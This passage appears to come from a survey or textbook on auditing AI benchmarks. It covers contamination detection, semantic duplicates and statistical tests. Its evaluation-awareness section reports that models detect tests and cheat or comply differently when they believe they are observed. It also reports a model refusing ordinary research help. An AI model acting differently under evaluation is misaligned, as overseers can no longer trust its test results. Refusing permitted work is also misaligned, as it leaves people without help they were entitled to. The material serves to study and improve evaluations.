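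On 11 open models with known training data, this method separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUROC of 0.952. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the models, so the method may partly detect how recent a text is. Lau and colleagues describe their results on commercial models as mainly exploratory.

Other detection methods have done poorly under realistic conditions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of them, not including the order test, on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. One method gave false alarms when the suspect items and the comparison items came from different distributions, and another needed more data than a typical benchmark provides.

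A negative result is informative only if the test could have detected a realistic amount of contamination. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, analyze tests that give each item a score and compare the average with that of matched clean items. The smallest share of exposed items that such a test would detect 80% of the time is roughly

2.486 / (e√m)

where m is the number of items and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. With 500 items and an e of 0.5, this gives 22%, so the test would often miss a benchmark with 50 leaked items. The formula was unreliable for small samples in their experiments and is best used as a rough guide.

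### The same problem in different words

Developers often remove evaluation items from training data by searching for long stretches of identical text. This misses semantic duplicates, training examples that pose essentially the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such duplicates in the full, published training data of the language model Olmo 3.

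The researchers converted a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the later training data into embeddings. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, they took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of the data and had a language model judge whether each was a duplicate. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The best published filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

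Spiesberger and colleagues call these shares lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms can greatly inflate the shares, because a single match is enough to count a problem as duplicated. With 100 candidates per problem, a false-alarm rate of 1.4% would by itself give 76% of problems at least one apparent duplicate. A manual check found that the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. A stronger judge rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. False alarms are less of a concern for the MBPP result, since about 40% of its sampled candidates were judged to be duplicates.

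To measure the effect on scores, they split benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. The table shows accuracy on two of the benchmarks. MuSR consists of reasoning problems such as murder mysteries, and its semantic duplicates here are newly generated versions of the problems.

| Training | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half |
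|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | – | 46.4% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, both kinds of duplicate raised accuracy by about 20 points on problems the model had not trained on. An auditor who compared leaked items with fresh ones from the same benchmark would find no gap and might conclude that contamination had no effect. But semantic duplicates did not help on a third benchmark, which consists of logic puzzles.

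A further experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination, with four semantic duplicates of each seen MuSR problem in 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than copies trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean copy's score fell. The amount was realistic only for each problem separately, because duplicates of 125 problems together made up 5% of the training data.

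Whether such a gain is misleading depends on how far one claims it generalizes. The model got better at new MuSR problems, so a claim about MuSR-style mysteries would be correct. A claim about reasoning in general needs evidence from a related benchmark. Scores on a separate set of detective puzzles did not improve, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those, so an improvement was unlikely to show up. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, however, raised accuracy on another programming benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%.

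Contamination may affect comparisons between models less than it affects their scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) finds that contamination raised scores fairly evenly across 47 public models.

### Safety benchmarks in safety training data

Researchers use many collections of harmful prompts to both train and test models. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, checked three benchmarks against a training corpus they had built from public safety datasets. Of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, 196 were in the corpus, including 185 exact copies. The overlap was only 2 of 520 prompts for AdvBench and 3 of 200 for the unsafe part of XSTest. BeaverTails was one of the corpus's sources, which probably explains the difference.

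An overlap of this size can noticeably change a refusal score. If a model refused all 196 familiar prompts and 70% of the others, its score would be 76%, which is six points too high, and no one could tell from the score alone. Lu and colleagues removed the overlapping prompts before comparing models. Their main finding, that safety text late in pretraining helps a model keep refusing after further training, still held on the remaining prompts. The overlap was easy to find because they had the corpus and most of the copies were exact, but a search for semantic duplicates might have found more.

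### Shared sources without shared items

Training and evaluation data can also come from the same hospital, laboratory or question generator without sharing any items. For example, Brown and colleagues generated new questions from VSI-Bench's templates.

A model doesn't always benefit when its training data and the test items share a source. Xu and colleagues compared SLAKE-En's images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers, a common source of training data. Depending on the image encoder, 4.2% or 19.8% of the test images had an extremely close match. The researchers inspected all 20 flagged images and found that at least 19 of the matches showed the same view of a different patient. The models did not consistently assign the correct answers a higher probability for these images than for the rest. But if all the benchmark's images resembled the training data in some way, the models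 would have an advantage across the whole benchmark, which this comparison can't detect.

Leave-one-source-out evaluation can detect whether a model has an advantage on sources it saw in training. The evaluator trains a model on every source except one, tests it on the missing source, and repeats this for each source, which amounts to cross-validation with whole sources as the folds. The scores estimate performance on a new source, whereas a random split estimates performance on new items from familiar sources. The method requires retraining, so it suits small classifiers better than finished language models. To test a finished model, an auditor would have to collect items from a new source.

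A study of chest X-rays shows how much the two estimates can differ. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They left out images from Indiana University's hospitals, which amounts to one round of the procedure. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the two training sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

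The higher score depended heavily on the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a model could reach an AUROC of 0.861 by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs. A network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the images. When the researchers selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both sources, performance at Indiana no longer differed significantly from performance on new images from the training sources (p = 0.88).

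The size of the drop is uncertain because only about 1% of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the Indiana score runs from 0.745 to 0.885, but even its upper end is well below 0.931.

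## Can models tell evaluation items from real use?

Language models can often tell whether a conversation comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use, much as the network in the chest X-ray study could tell which hospital system an image came from. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and they measure it by showing a model transcripts of both kinds and asking which is which. This is a classifier two-sample test, in which a classifier's success at telling two samples apart shows that they differ. Here the classifier is the model under evaluation, and it does the task without being trained for it.

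A model that recognizes evaluations could behave differently in them. If it refuses harmful requests only when it classifies them as tests, its refusal score doesn't predict how it will respond to users. Even if the model behaves the same everywhere, its ability to tell evaluation items from real requests is a problem because it shows that the two differ visibly. That difference undermines the fifth assumption behind a general claim.

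### How well do models sort the transcripts?

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. As Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) recount in *EvalDetectBench*, the best AUROC among nine frontier models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out work. (Guessing gives 0.5.)

Li and colleagues' own test, released in September 2026, has 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 real ones. After each transcript, the model answers up to five either/or questions, such as whether the output is for a user or for someone who will score it. The share of "evaluation" answers is the transcript's score. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well for one model can work badly for another. AUROC for the 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and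 Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Newer models did better than older ones from the same developer, and none of the 12 is more recent than March 2026, so current models may well do better.

Three of the strongest models gave each of 13 benchmarks an average score above 0.83. Some items contain obvious signs that they are tests. For example, one is a request for a financial spreadsheet with a note that the final message will be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as decisive, but GPT-5.4 still treated the request as a practical business task. Models may also have memorized some of the items, since many come from public benchmarks.

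The models often suspected a test when there was none. In a separate experiment with real coding sessions, about half of the answers from six models were "evaluation". Asking the question may have made them more suspicious. But if they are this suspicious without being asked, a model that became more careful whenever it suspected a test would also be more careful in many real conversations.

Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice spontaneously, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

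### The sorting test can have hidden regularities of its own

A high AUROC shows that the two sets of transcripts differ, but the difference may have little to do with evaluation. In Li and colleagues' data, 76% of the evaluation transcripts are chats rather than agentic tasks, compared with 56% of the real ones. A rule based only on this difference, which labeled every chat an evaluation and everything else real use, would get an AUROC of 0.60.

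The real transcripts also contain replies from many different models. Li and colleagues had six models judge real sessions produced by each of the six, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, even though all the sessions were real.

To find out whether the replies or the users' requests were the cause, Li and colleagues cut each conversation down to its first request and had the judges write their own replies. The differences between the groups shrank by about a third, and the requests originally sent to Claude Opus 4.5 now looked the most test-like. Writing style therefore seems to matter more than the requests. The researchers recommend taking real transcripts from the judge's own model family, and they offer a statistical correction for when that is impossible.

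### Does the detector recognize evaluations or their format?

Other studies train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chats. This method doesn't rely on the model to answer honestly, but the probe can use any feature that differs between the two training sets. It could rely on layout, for example, because benchmark questions tend to have rigid formats, such as four lettered options, that are rare in chats.

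Devbunova (2026) tested how much this matters in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The study crossed format with context to get four groups of prompts. Ordinary data lack real users' requests in benchmark format, so a language model rewrote such requests as benchmark questions. One probe was trained in the usual way, on benchmarks and chats. Another was trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The last two columns show the share of prompts each probe labeled as evaluations.

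| Prompts | True context | Format | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | Conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests to a chatbot | Ordinary use | Conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same kind of requests, rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

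A rule based only on format would label 100%, 0%, 0% and 100% of these groups as evaluations, and the usual probe's rates are very close to those. Length doesn't explain the result, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chats used for training. Tone doesn't explain it either, because when the language model rewrote users' requests in formal, academic prose without changing their structure, the probe labeled almost none of them as evaluations.

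This is strong evidence that the usual probe learned format, but much weaker evidence that the second probe learned context, although Devbunova interprets it that way. The four groups come from a few sources, and the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, so the second probe could have succeeded by recognizing MuTual's dialogues and the rewriting model's style. Its results on safety benchmarks suggest this, because it labeled none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations, although all of them are evaluation items. Leaving one source out of training at a time, as in the X-ray study, would be a better test.

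The objection also applies to claims about larger models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that probes detect evaluations better in larger models, following a power law across 15 models. The study trained its probes on 203 artificial examples, including "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", and did not separate format from context. It also measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that ranked the prompts backwards could count as a success. The main analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend.

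### More than one ability

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well 37 open models could tell evaluations from real use in 500 of Needham and colleagues' chat transcripts. Model size made little difference, with AUROC rising by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Training a model to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

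The best score on Devbunova's four groups of prompts was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, close to guessing, down from 0.676 on the transcripts. These prompts are shorter than whole conversations and contain fewer clues of any kind, so format may not account for the entire drop. But several models classified nearly all the benchmark-style prompts as evaluations, whether or not they were, and Devbunova's first probe had the same error.

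Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models, including how well each model sorted transcripts, how well a probe worked on its activations, and how much its behavior changed with the framing of a request. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant, though measures of a single ability should correlate with one another.

With only 32 models, a modest relationship could exist without being statistically significant. For example, the correlation between models' scores on sorting transcripts and on sorting Devbunova's prompts was −0.18, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.2. The interval is wide, but it excludes the strong positive correlation expected if both were good measures of the same thing, so a model's score on one measure is a poor guide to its score on another.

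The significant correlation, −0.79, holds after correction for 15 tests. Models that were better at sorting transcripts changed their answers to harmful requests less when the framing changed. One would expect the opposite if better detection always led to more strategic behavior.

### Separating the task from the environment

An evaluation can look artificial because of its task or its setting. A request to help weaken a safety system might seem suspicious in any setting, and a simulated computer that returns implausible files might seem suspicious whatever the task. Comparing evaluations with real use changes both task and setting, so it can't show which difference the model detected.

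*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes a study of coding assistants by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The evaluation gives a model research tasks at a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety work. For comparison, the researchers summarized tasks from logs of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and ran those tasks again in the simulation.

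| | Real environment | Simulated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding tasks | Staff's logged sessions | The same tasks, simulated |
| Research tasks with a chance of sabotage | No data | The evaluation |

The two groups in the top row differ mainly in their environment. When shown one transcript from each, the best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, identified the simulated one 62% of the time, and most of the models tested scored below the 50% expected from guessing. (A score far below 50% would also be evidence of a difference, because a model can't be consistently wrong without detecting one.) But the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from the real sessions. Changing the environment alone had little effect, so the models probably recognized these scenarios by their tasks, and they often cited the high stakes in their explanations.

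The simulation might also be less convincing for sensitive research than for routine coding, but checking this would require real sessions with sensitive tasks, which the comparison lacks. In addition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the replies in all the real sessions, while each judge wrote the replies in the simulated sessions it assessed. Given Li and colleagues' results, this difference could have made the transcripts easier or harder to tell apart.

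Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, and that it does limited harm if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. Two real requests from their own work suggest how models might behave in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text for the study, and at first refused to help with a project on making models report that they were in real use. Both refusals resembled those in the simulation, but two incidents are too few to estimate a rate.

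Another approach is to build the evaluation from real conversations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two such methods. One replays a real session and adds the test request at the end. The other has a new model rewrite replies in real conversations, and models label the results as tests about as often as they label ordinary traffic as tests. These methods make the environment realistic, but not necessarily the style. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variance in scores.

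### Does a model act on what it detects?

Sorting transcripts correctly doesn't show that a model would behave differently in a test. To show that, a researcher has to keep the task the same, change only whether the model believes it is being tested, and compare what it does.

peralice (2026) tried this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment. It also shows what the model does when someone tells it about the test, which is different from what it does when it has to work this out.

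An experiment that tells models they are being graded should also test a different added line for comparison. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it instead added that the situation was real. Perhaps models become more careful whenever a prompt stresses that the answer matters, not only when they expect to be graded.

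Researchers can also alter a model's internal activations without changing the prompt. When Nayan and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations toward "evaluation", the model complied with more harmful requests, and when they pushed them toward "real use", it complied with fewer. Compliance changed by up to 7.5 percentage points, and random changes to the activations had no such effect. Anthropic suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. According to unofficial notes titled *Evaluation Awareness*, this made the model more likely to cooperate with misuse but had little effect on deception. Evaluation awareness may therefore make one model safer and another less safe, so its effect has to be measured for each model and each kind of behavior.

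The gap in compliance may often be small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a gap above 1%.

Developers' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, contain more evidence about whether models detect tests than about the effects of detection. Many count how often a model mentions being tested. In the UK study, the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Raw counts need a baseline from real use, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides. It finds similar rates in evaluations and real traffic, except on a test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It also notes that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

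Anthropic also examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an automated judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. For earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

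A repetitive evaluation set sometimes helps a model recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explains that the model often mentioned being tested. Because the set consisted of variants of only three scenarios, Anthropic assumed that the model also recognized the tests when it didn't say so.

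A perfect score is especially hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model never went beyond its authorized target in a test with very difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. The newer model may be better behaved, or it may be better at recognizing this kind of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would need to compare this result with the model's behavior on equally difficult tasks in real use, or in a simulation that the model can't distinguish from real use.

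## When can the result of such a test be trusted?

An accuracy slightly above chance can come from a small regularity or from luck. Suppose a classifier tries to tell published mug photographs from randomly turned ones and gets 110 of 200 held-out photographs right. If the two kinds don't differ, each answer is a coin toss. The standard error of the accuracy is then √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points, and

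z = (0.55 − 0.50) / 0.0354 = 1.4

Chance alone would produce a z at least this high about 8% of the time, so the 55% is weak evidence of a regularity. The result is also weak evidence against a regularity, because a test this small would often miss a real difference.

### How many items does the test need?

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, give a formula for the approximate power of a classifier test:

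power = Φ( (ε√n − ½c) / √(¼ − ε²) )

Here n is the number of held-out items, ε is the amount by which the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 50%, and c is the cut-off for z, which is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a true accuracy of 55% and 200 items, the power is only 41%. For 80% power, the expression inside Φ has to equal 0.842, which gives

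n = ( (½ × 1.645 + 0.842 × √(0.25 − 0.0025)) / 0.05 )² ≈ 616

The auditor therefore needs about 620 held-out items. This number falls to about 150 if the classifier is right 60% of the time and rises to about 3,900 if it is right 52% of the time.

Items held out for testing can't be used to train the classifier, and a flexible classifier needs more training data than a simple one. A larger held-out set raises n but may lower ε because it leaves fewer items for training, so the best split depends on the data.

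*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) describes a further problem with very small sets. Accuracy on 40 items can take only about 40 values, so the test loses some power. At the 5% level, the classifier has to get at least 26 of the 40 right, and the real false-alarm rate is only 4.0%. Using the classifier's confidence in each answer, instead of counting correct answers, avoids this problem.

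The choice of test can matter as much as the number of items. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared seven tests for detecting a difference between two categories of machine-learning conference papers, with 149 papers held out. The classifier test detected the difference in every run, while the weakest kernel-based test detected it in 5% of runs.

### Tiny departures in large sets

With enough data, a test of exact equality will almost always reject, because no real dataset matches an idealized distribution perfectly. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) gives this as one reason to test for something other than equality.

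In the earlier example of 40,000 mug photographs with 26% of the handles facing right, the chi-square statistic is 21.3 if the rest are evenly divided, and the p-value is about 0.00009. That is smaller than the 0.00025 for the original 40 photographs, where 55% faced right. But for the classifier that recognizes 90% of right-facing mugs and 50% of the others, the imbalance raises the score by only 0.4 percentage points in the large set, compared with 12 in the small one. People using the benchmark care about the effect on the score, so an auditor should report it alongside the p-value.

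Even when nobody knows how a model's accuracy varies with the regularity, the classifier test gives a rough limit on how much the model's average score can differ between original and transformed items. If the best possible classifier distinguishes the two with accuracy a, the difference cannot exceed 2a − 1 for any model, on a scale from 0 to 1. An accuracy of 50.5% on 100,000 held-out items is highly significant (z = 3.2), but it corresponds to a difference of at most one percentage point. For the 40 mugs, the best accuracy is 65%, so the limit is 30 points. A real classifier usually falls short of the best possible one, so the true limit may be higher than the one calculated from its accuracy.

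A few corrupted records can also cause a rejection. In *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, Schrab and Kim (2025) developed permutation tests that control the false-alarm rate even when some of the data are corrupted.

### Testing many features

An auditor who tests 100 harmless features at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold in the vocabulary-wide z-test, limits the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. Two other methods flag more features. Suppose an auditor tests ten features and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.021 and five values above 0.05.

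| Method | Threshold for the kth smallest p-value | Features flagged | What it keeps at or below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.05/10 | 2 | Chance of any false alarm |
| Holm | 0.05/(11 − k), stopping at the first failure | 3 | Chance of any false alarm |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.05 × k/10, flagging everything up to the largest k that passes | 5 | Expected share of false alarms among flagged features |

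Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never flags fewer features. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged features that are false alarms. It suits a shortlist that a person will review, since checking one harmless feature in 20 takes little time. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

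The same correction applies to comparisons between models. Chandrahas ranked nine models by their published scores on MMLU's 14,042 questions, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant, though each would have been significant if tested alone, with a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.03. Chandrahas had only the models' overall scores, and comparing their answers question by question might have shown more of the gaps to be significant.

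Corrections for multiple testing require a count of every test, which is difficult when an auditor has browsed the items, followed hunches and tried several networks. The auditor can solve this by splitting the data. They search one half freely, write down the few features that look suspicious, and test only those on the other half, correcting for that short list. This leaves only half the data for the final tests, so if the list of features is fixed in advance, it is usually better to use the whole set and correct for every test.

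### Showing that a departure is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that a dataset lacks the regularity. If the classifier gets 100 of 200 photographs right, its true accuracy could still be as high as 55.8% (a one-sided 95% limit), which would allow a difference in scores of nearly 12 points.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest tolerable departure. The null hypothesis is that the real departure is at least that large, so rejecting it is evidence that the departure is smaller. Pharmacologists used the method early on to check that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one.

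For the mugs, the auditor might tolerate a right-facing share between 20% and 30%. The simplest procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to reject a share of 20% or less and the other to reject a share of 30% or more. If both reject at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the share is within the margin. This is equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 20% and 30%.

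| Photographs | Observed share | 90% interval | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 13.7% to 36.3% | Not shown |
| 400 | 27% | 23.3% to 30.7% | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 27% | 24.7% to 29.3% | Yes |
| 4,000 | 27% | 25.8% to 28.2% | Yes |

The 40 photographs in the first row are perfectly balanced, but there are too few of them to prove it. In the last row, the share differs significantly from 25% (p = 0.004), but the difference is within the margin and therefore tolerable. If the whole interval lay outside the margin, the difference would be too large. If the interval crossed the edge of the margin, the auditor would need more data.

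Liu and Gandy extend equivalence testing from single numbers to whole distributions, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the distance. One version of their test relies on a normal approximation and can wrongly declare distributions equivalent too often when the margin or the sample is small. Another version resamples the data and controls this error better, but has less power. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) also tests whether two distributions are within a set tolerance, rather than whether they are identical.

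The margin is harder to choose for an MMD, because its units mean little by themselves. Liu and Gandy suggest using the smallest departure that the test has a chosen power to detect. This is convenient, but it bases the margin on the test's sensitivity instead of the auditor's tolerance, so a small dataset would get a wide margin. It is better to start from the error in the score that the auditor can accept. For the mug classifier above, moving the right-facing share by five points changes the score by two, so an auditor who can accept a two-point error can accept a five-point margin.

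### Near-copies in different folds

Cross-validation can overstate how well a probe predicts new items. Suppose every item in a set has an exact copy, and the binary labels are random except that copies share one. Nothing in the set would help predict the label of a new item. But in five-fold cross-validation with random folds, about 80% of items have their copy in the training data, so a probe that looks up the copy when it can and guesses otherwise will score about 90%.

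Paired items with opposite labels can have the reverse effect. In a set with one true and one false answer to each question, a probe that copies the label of the most similar training item will often pick the wrong label and score below chance. Keeping related items in the same fold prevents both effects.

Brown and colleagues measured how much this matters for the simpler of their two probes, the one with hand-made features.

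| Benchmark | Simple baseline | Random folds | Grouped folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, grouped by scene | 34.0 (most frequent answers) | 43.0 | 38.8 |
| CV-Bench, grouped by image | 41.8 (guessing) | 56.1 | 55.7 |

On VSI-Bench, grouping cut the probe's lead over the baseline from 9.0 to 4.8 points. Most of the drop was in questions about the order in which objects appear in a video. Questions about the same video share that order, so an answer in the training folds can reveal another in the test fold. The cues about object sizes and counts remained. Grouping made little difference on CV-Bench or to the language-model probe's gain on VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both grouped and ungrouped scores. The grouped score is the better guide to regularities that would carry over to new scenes.

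Grouping the folds doesn't make the held-out answers independent, so the formula for z at the start of this section still overstates significance when items are clustered. A more reliable p-value comes from shuffling the labels in a way that preserves the group structure and repeating the whole cross-validation after each shuffle.

### Checking a growing set repeatedly

Maintainers of an evaluation set that grows over time may want to test it after every addition. With an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five evenly spaced checks and 19% after ten. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that someone who keeps checking is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

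Tests based on betting avoid this problem. The auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2023) turns the classifier test into a betting game of this kind.

1. When a new photograph arrives, toss a coin to decide whether to give it a random turn or leave it alone.
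2. Have the classifier guess which happened, and stake a fraction λ of the capital on its guess.
3. Multiply the capital by 1 + λ if the guess is right and by 1 − λ if it is wrong.
4. Retrain the classifier with the new photograph, and continue.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the capital ever reaches 20.

Under the null hypothesis that turning makes no difference, the capital stays the same on average, whatever the betting strategy. At any point, the capital is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance of the capital ever reaching 1/α to at most α. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, no matter how often the auditor checks the capital or when the audit stops.

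Suppose λ is 0.2 and the classifier is right 60% of the time. The capital is about 2.7 after 50 photographs and 7.5 after 100. After 150 it is 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ = 20.5, and the auditor can reject. If the classifier were right only half the time, the capital would fall to about 0.13 after 100 photographs. A test that lets the auditor look at any time needs more photographs. With the same classifier accuracy, an ordinary one-sided test would need only about 70, provided the auditor had fixed that number in advance. The best λ isn't known beforehand, so Podkopaev and Ramdas adjust it from earlier results.

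Clusters of similar items can exaggerate the evidence here too. Ten correct guesses about near-identical photographs would multiply the capital by 6.2, although they amount to one piece of evidence. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), an audit of whether models can read financial price charts, handles this by betting on the average of each independent block of items.

A related method checks whether new items resemble earlier ones. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's capital at fair odds. A conformal test martingale is the capital of someone betting that a stream of items is not exchangeable. The method gives each item a score, such as a prompt's length, and a conformal p-value, which is the share of items so far with a lower score, breaking ties at random. If the stream is exchangeable, the p-values are independent and evenly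 spread between 0 and 1. A simple bet on high p-values multiplies the capital by 1 + (p − 0.5) after each item. Nine prompts in a row with a p of 0.9 would raise it from 1 to 1.4⁹, or 20.7.

The bets use only these p-values because, according to *Betting on Moments* (2026), a martingale that uses the full data must stay constant under exchangeability and so has no power.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) tried the method in *Retrain or not retrain* on chemical measurements of 1,000 white wines followed by red ones, with a threshold of 100. The median alarm came after 29 red wines when the score was the distance to the most similar wine in the training data, and after 720 when the score was the size of one model's error in predicting wine quality.

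The capital tends to shrink while nothing changes, so a later change takes longer to detect. The CUSUM procedure corrects for this by measuring how much the capital has grown since its lowest point. Its guarantee is weaker, because it limits how soon false alarms occur on average, not the chance of ever having one. Neither version detects a regularity that was there from the beginning, because a stream in which every prompt uses the same template can still be exchangeable.

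### What does a pass rule out?

Even with enough data and a valid p-value, a test finds only regularities that its features, kernel, network or group of transformations can express. Searching directly for the worst transformation doesn't solve this in general, because that search is computationally intractable.

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a dataset with an extreme form of the problem. They added one code word to each sentence of an SNLI pair and made the combination determine the label. For example, A in the first sentence and B in the second meant entailment, while A and F meant contradiction. Neither code word alone predicts the label, so a probe given only one sentence cannot exploit the code, but a model given both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

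A milder case occurs in the real SNLI. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so one word was enough to solve 15% of the items that had seemed to need the whole first sentence. For instance, the word "camera" helped the classifier label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling.

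In the test by Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, an auditor looks for a subgroup of inputs on which a model performs badly, and can change which subgroup to target after every result. They define passing as rejecting the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find such a subgroup. A pass shows that no such subgroup exists only if the strategy is guaranteed to eventually find one whenever there is one.

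One response is to use the strongest probe available. Researchers who study what language models represent internally have debated the same question. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, describes the argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present, because a stronger probe will miss less than a weak one.

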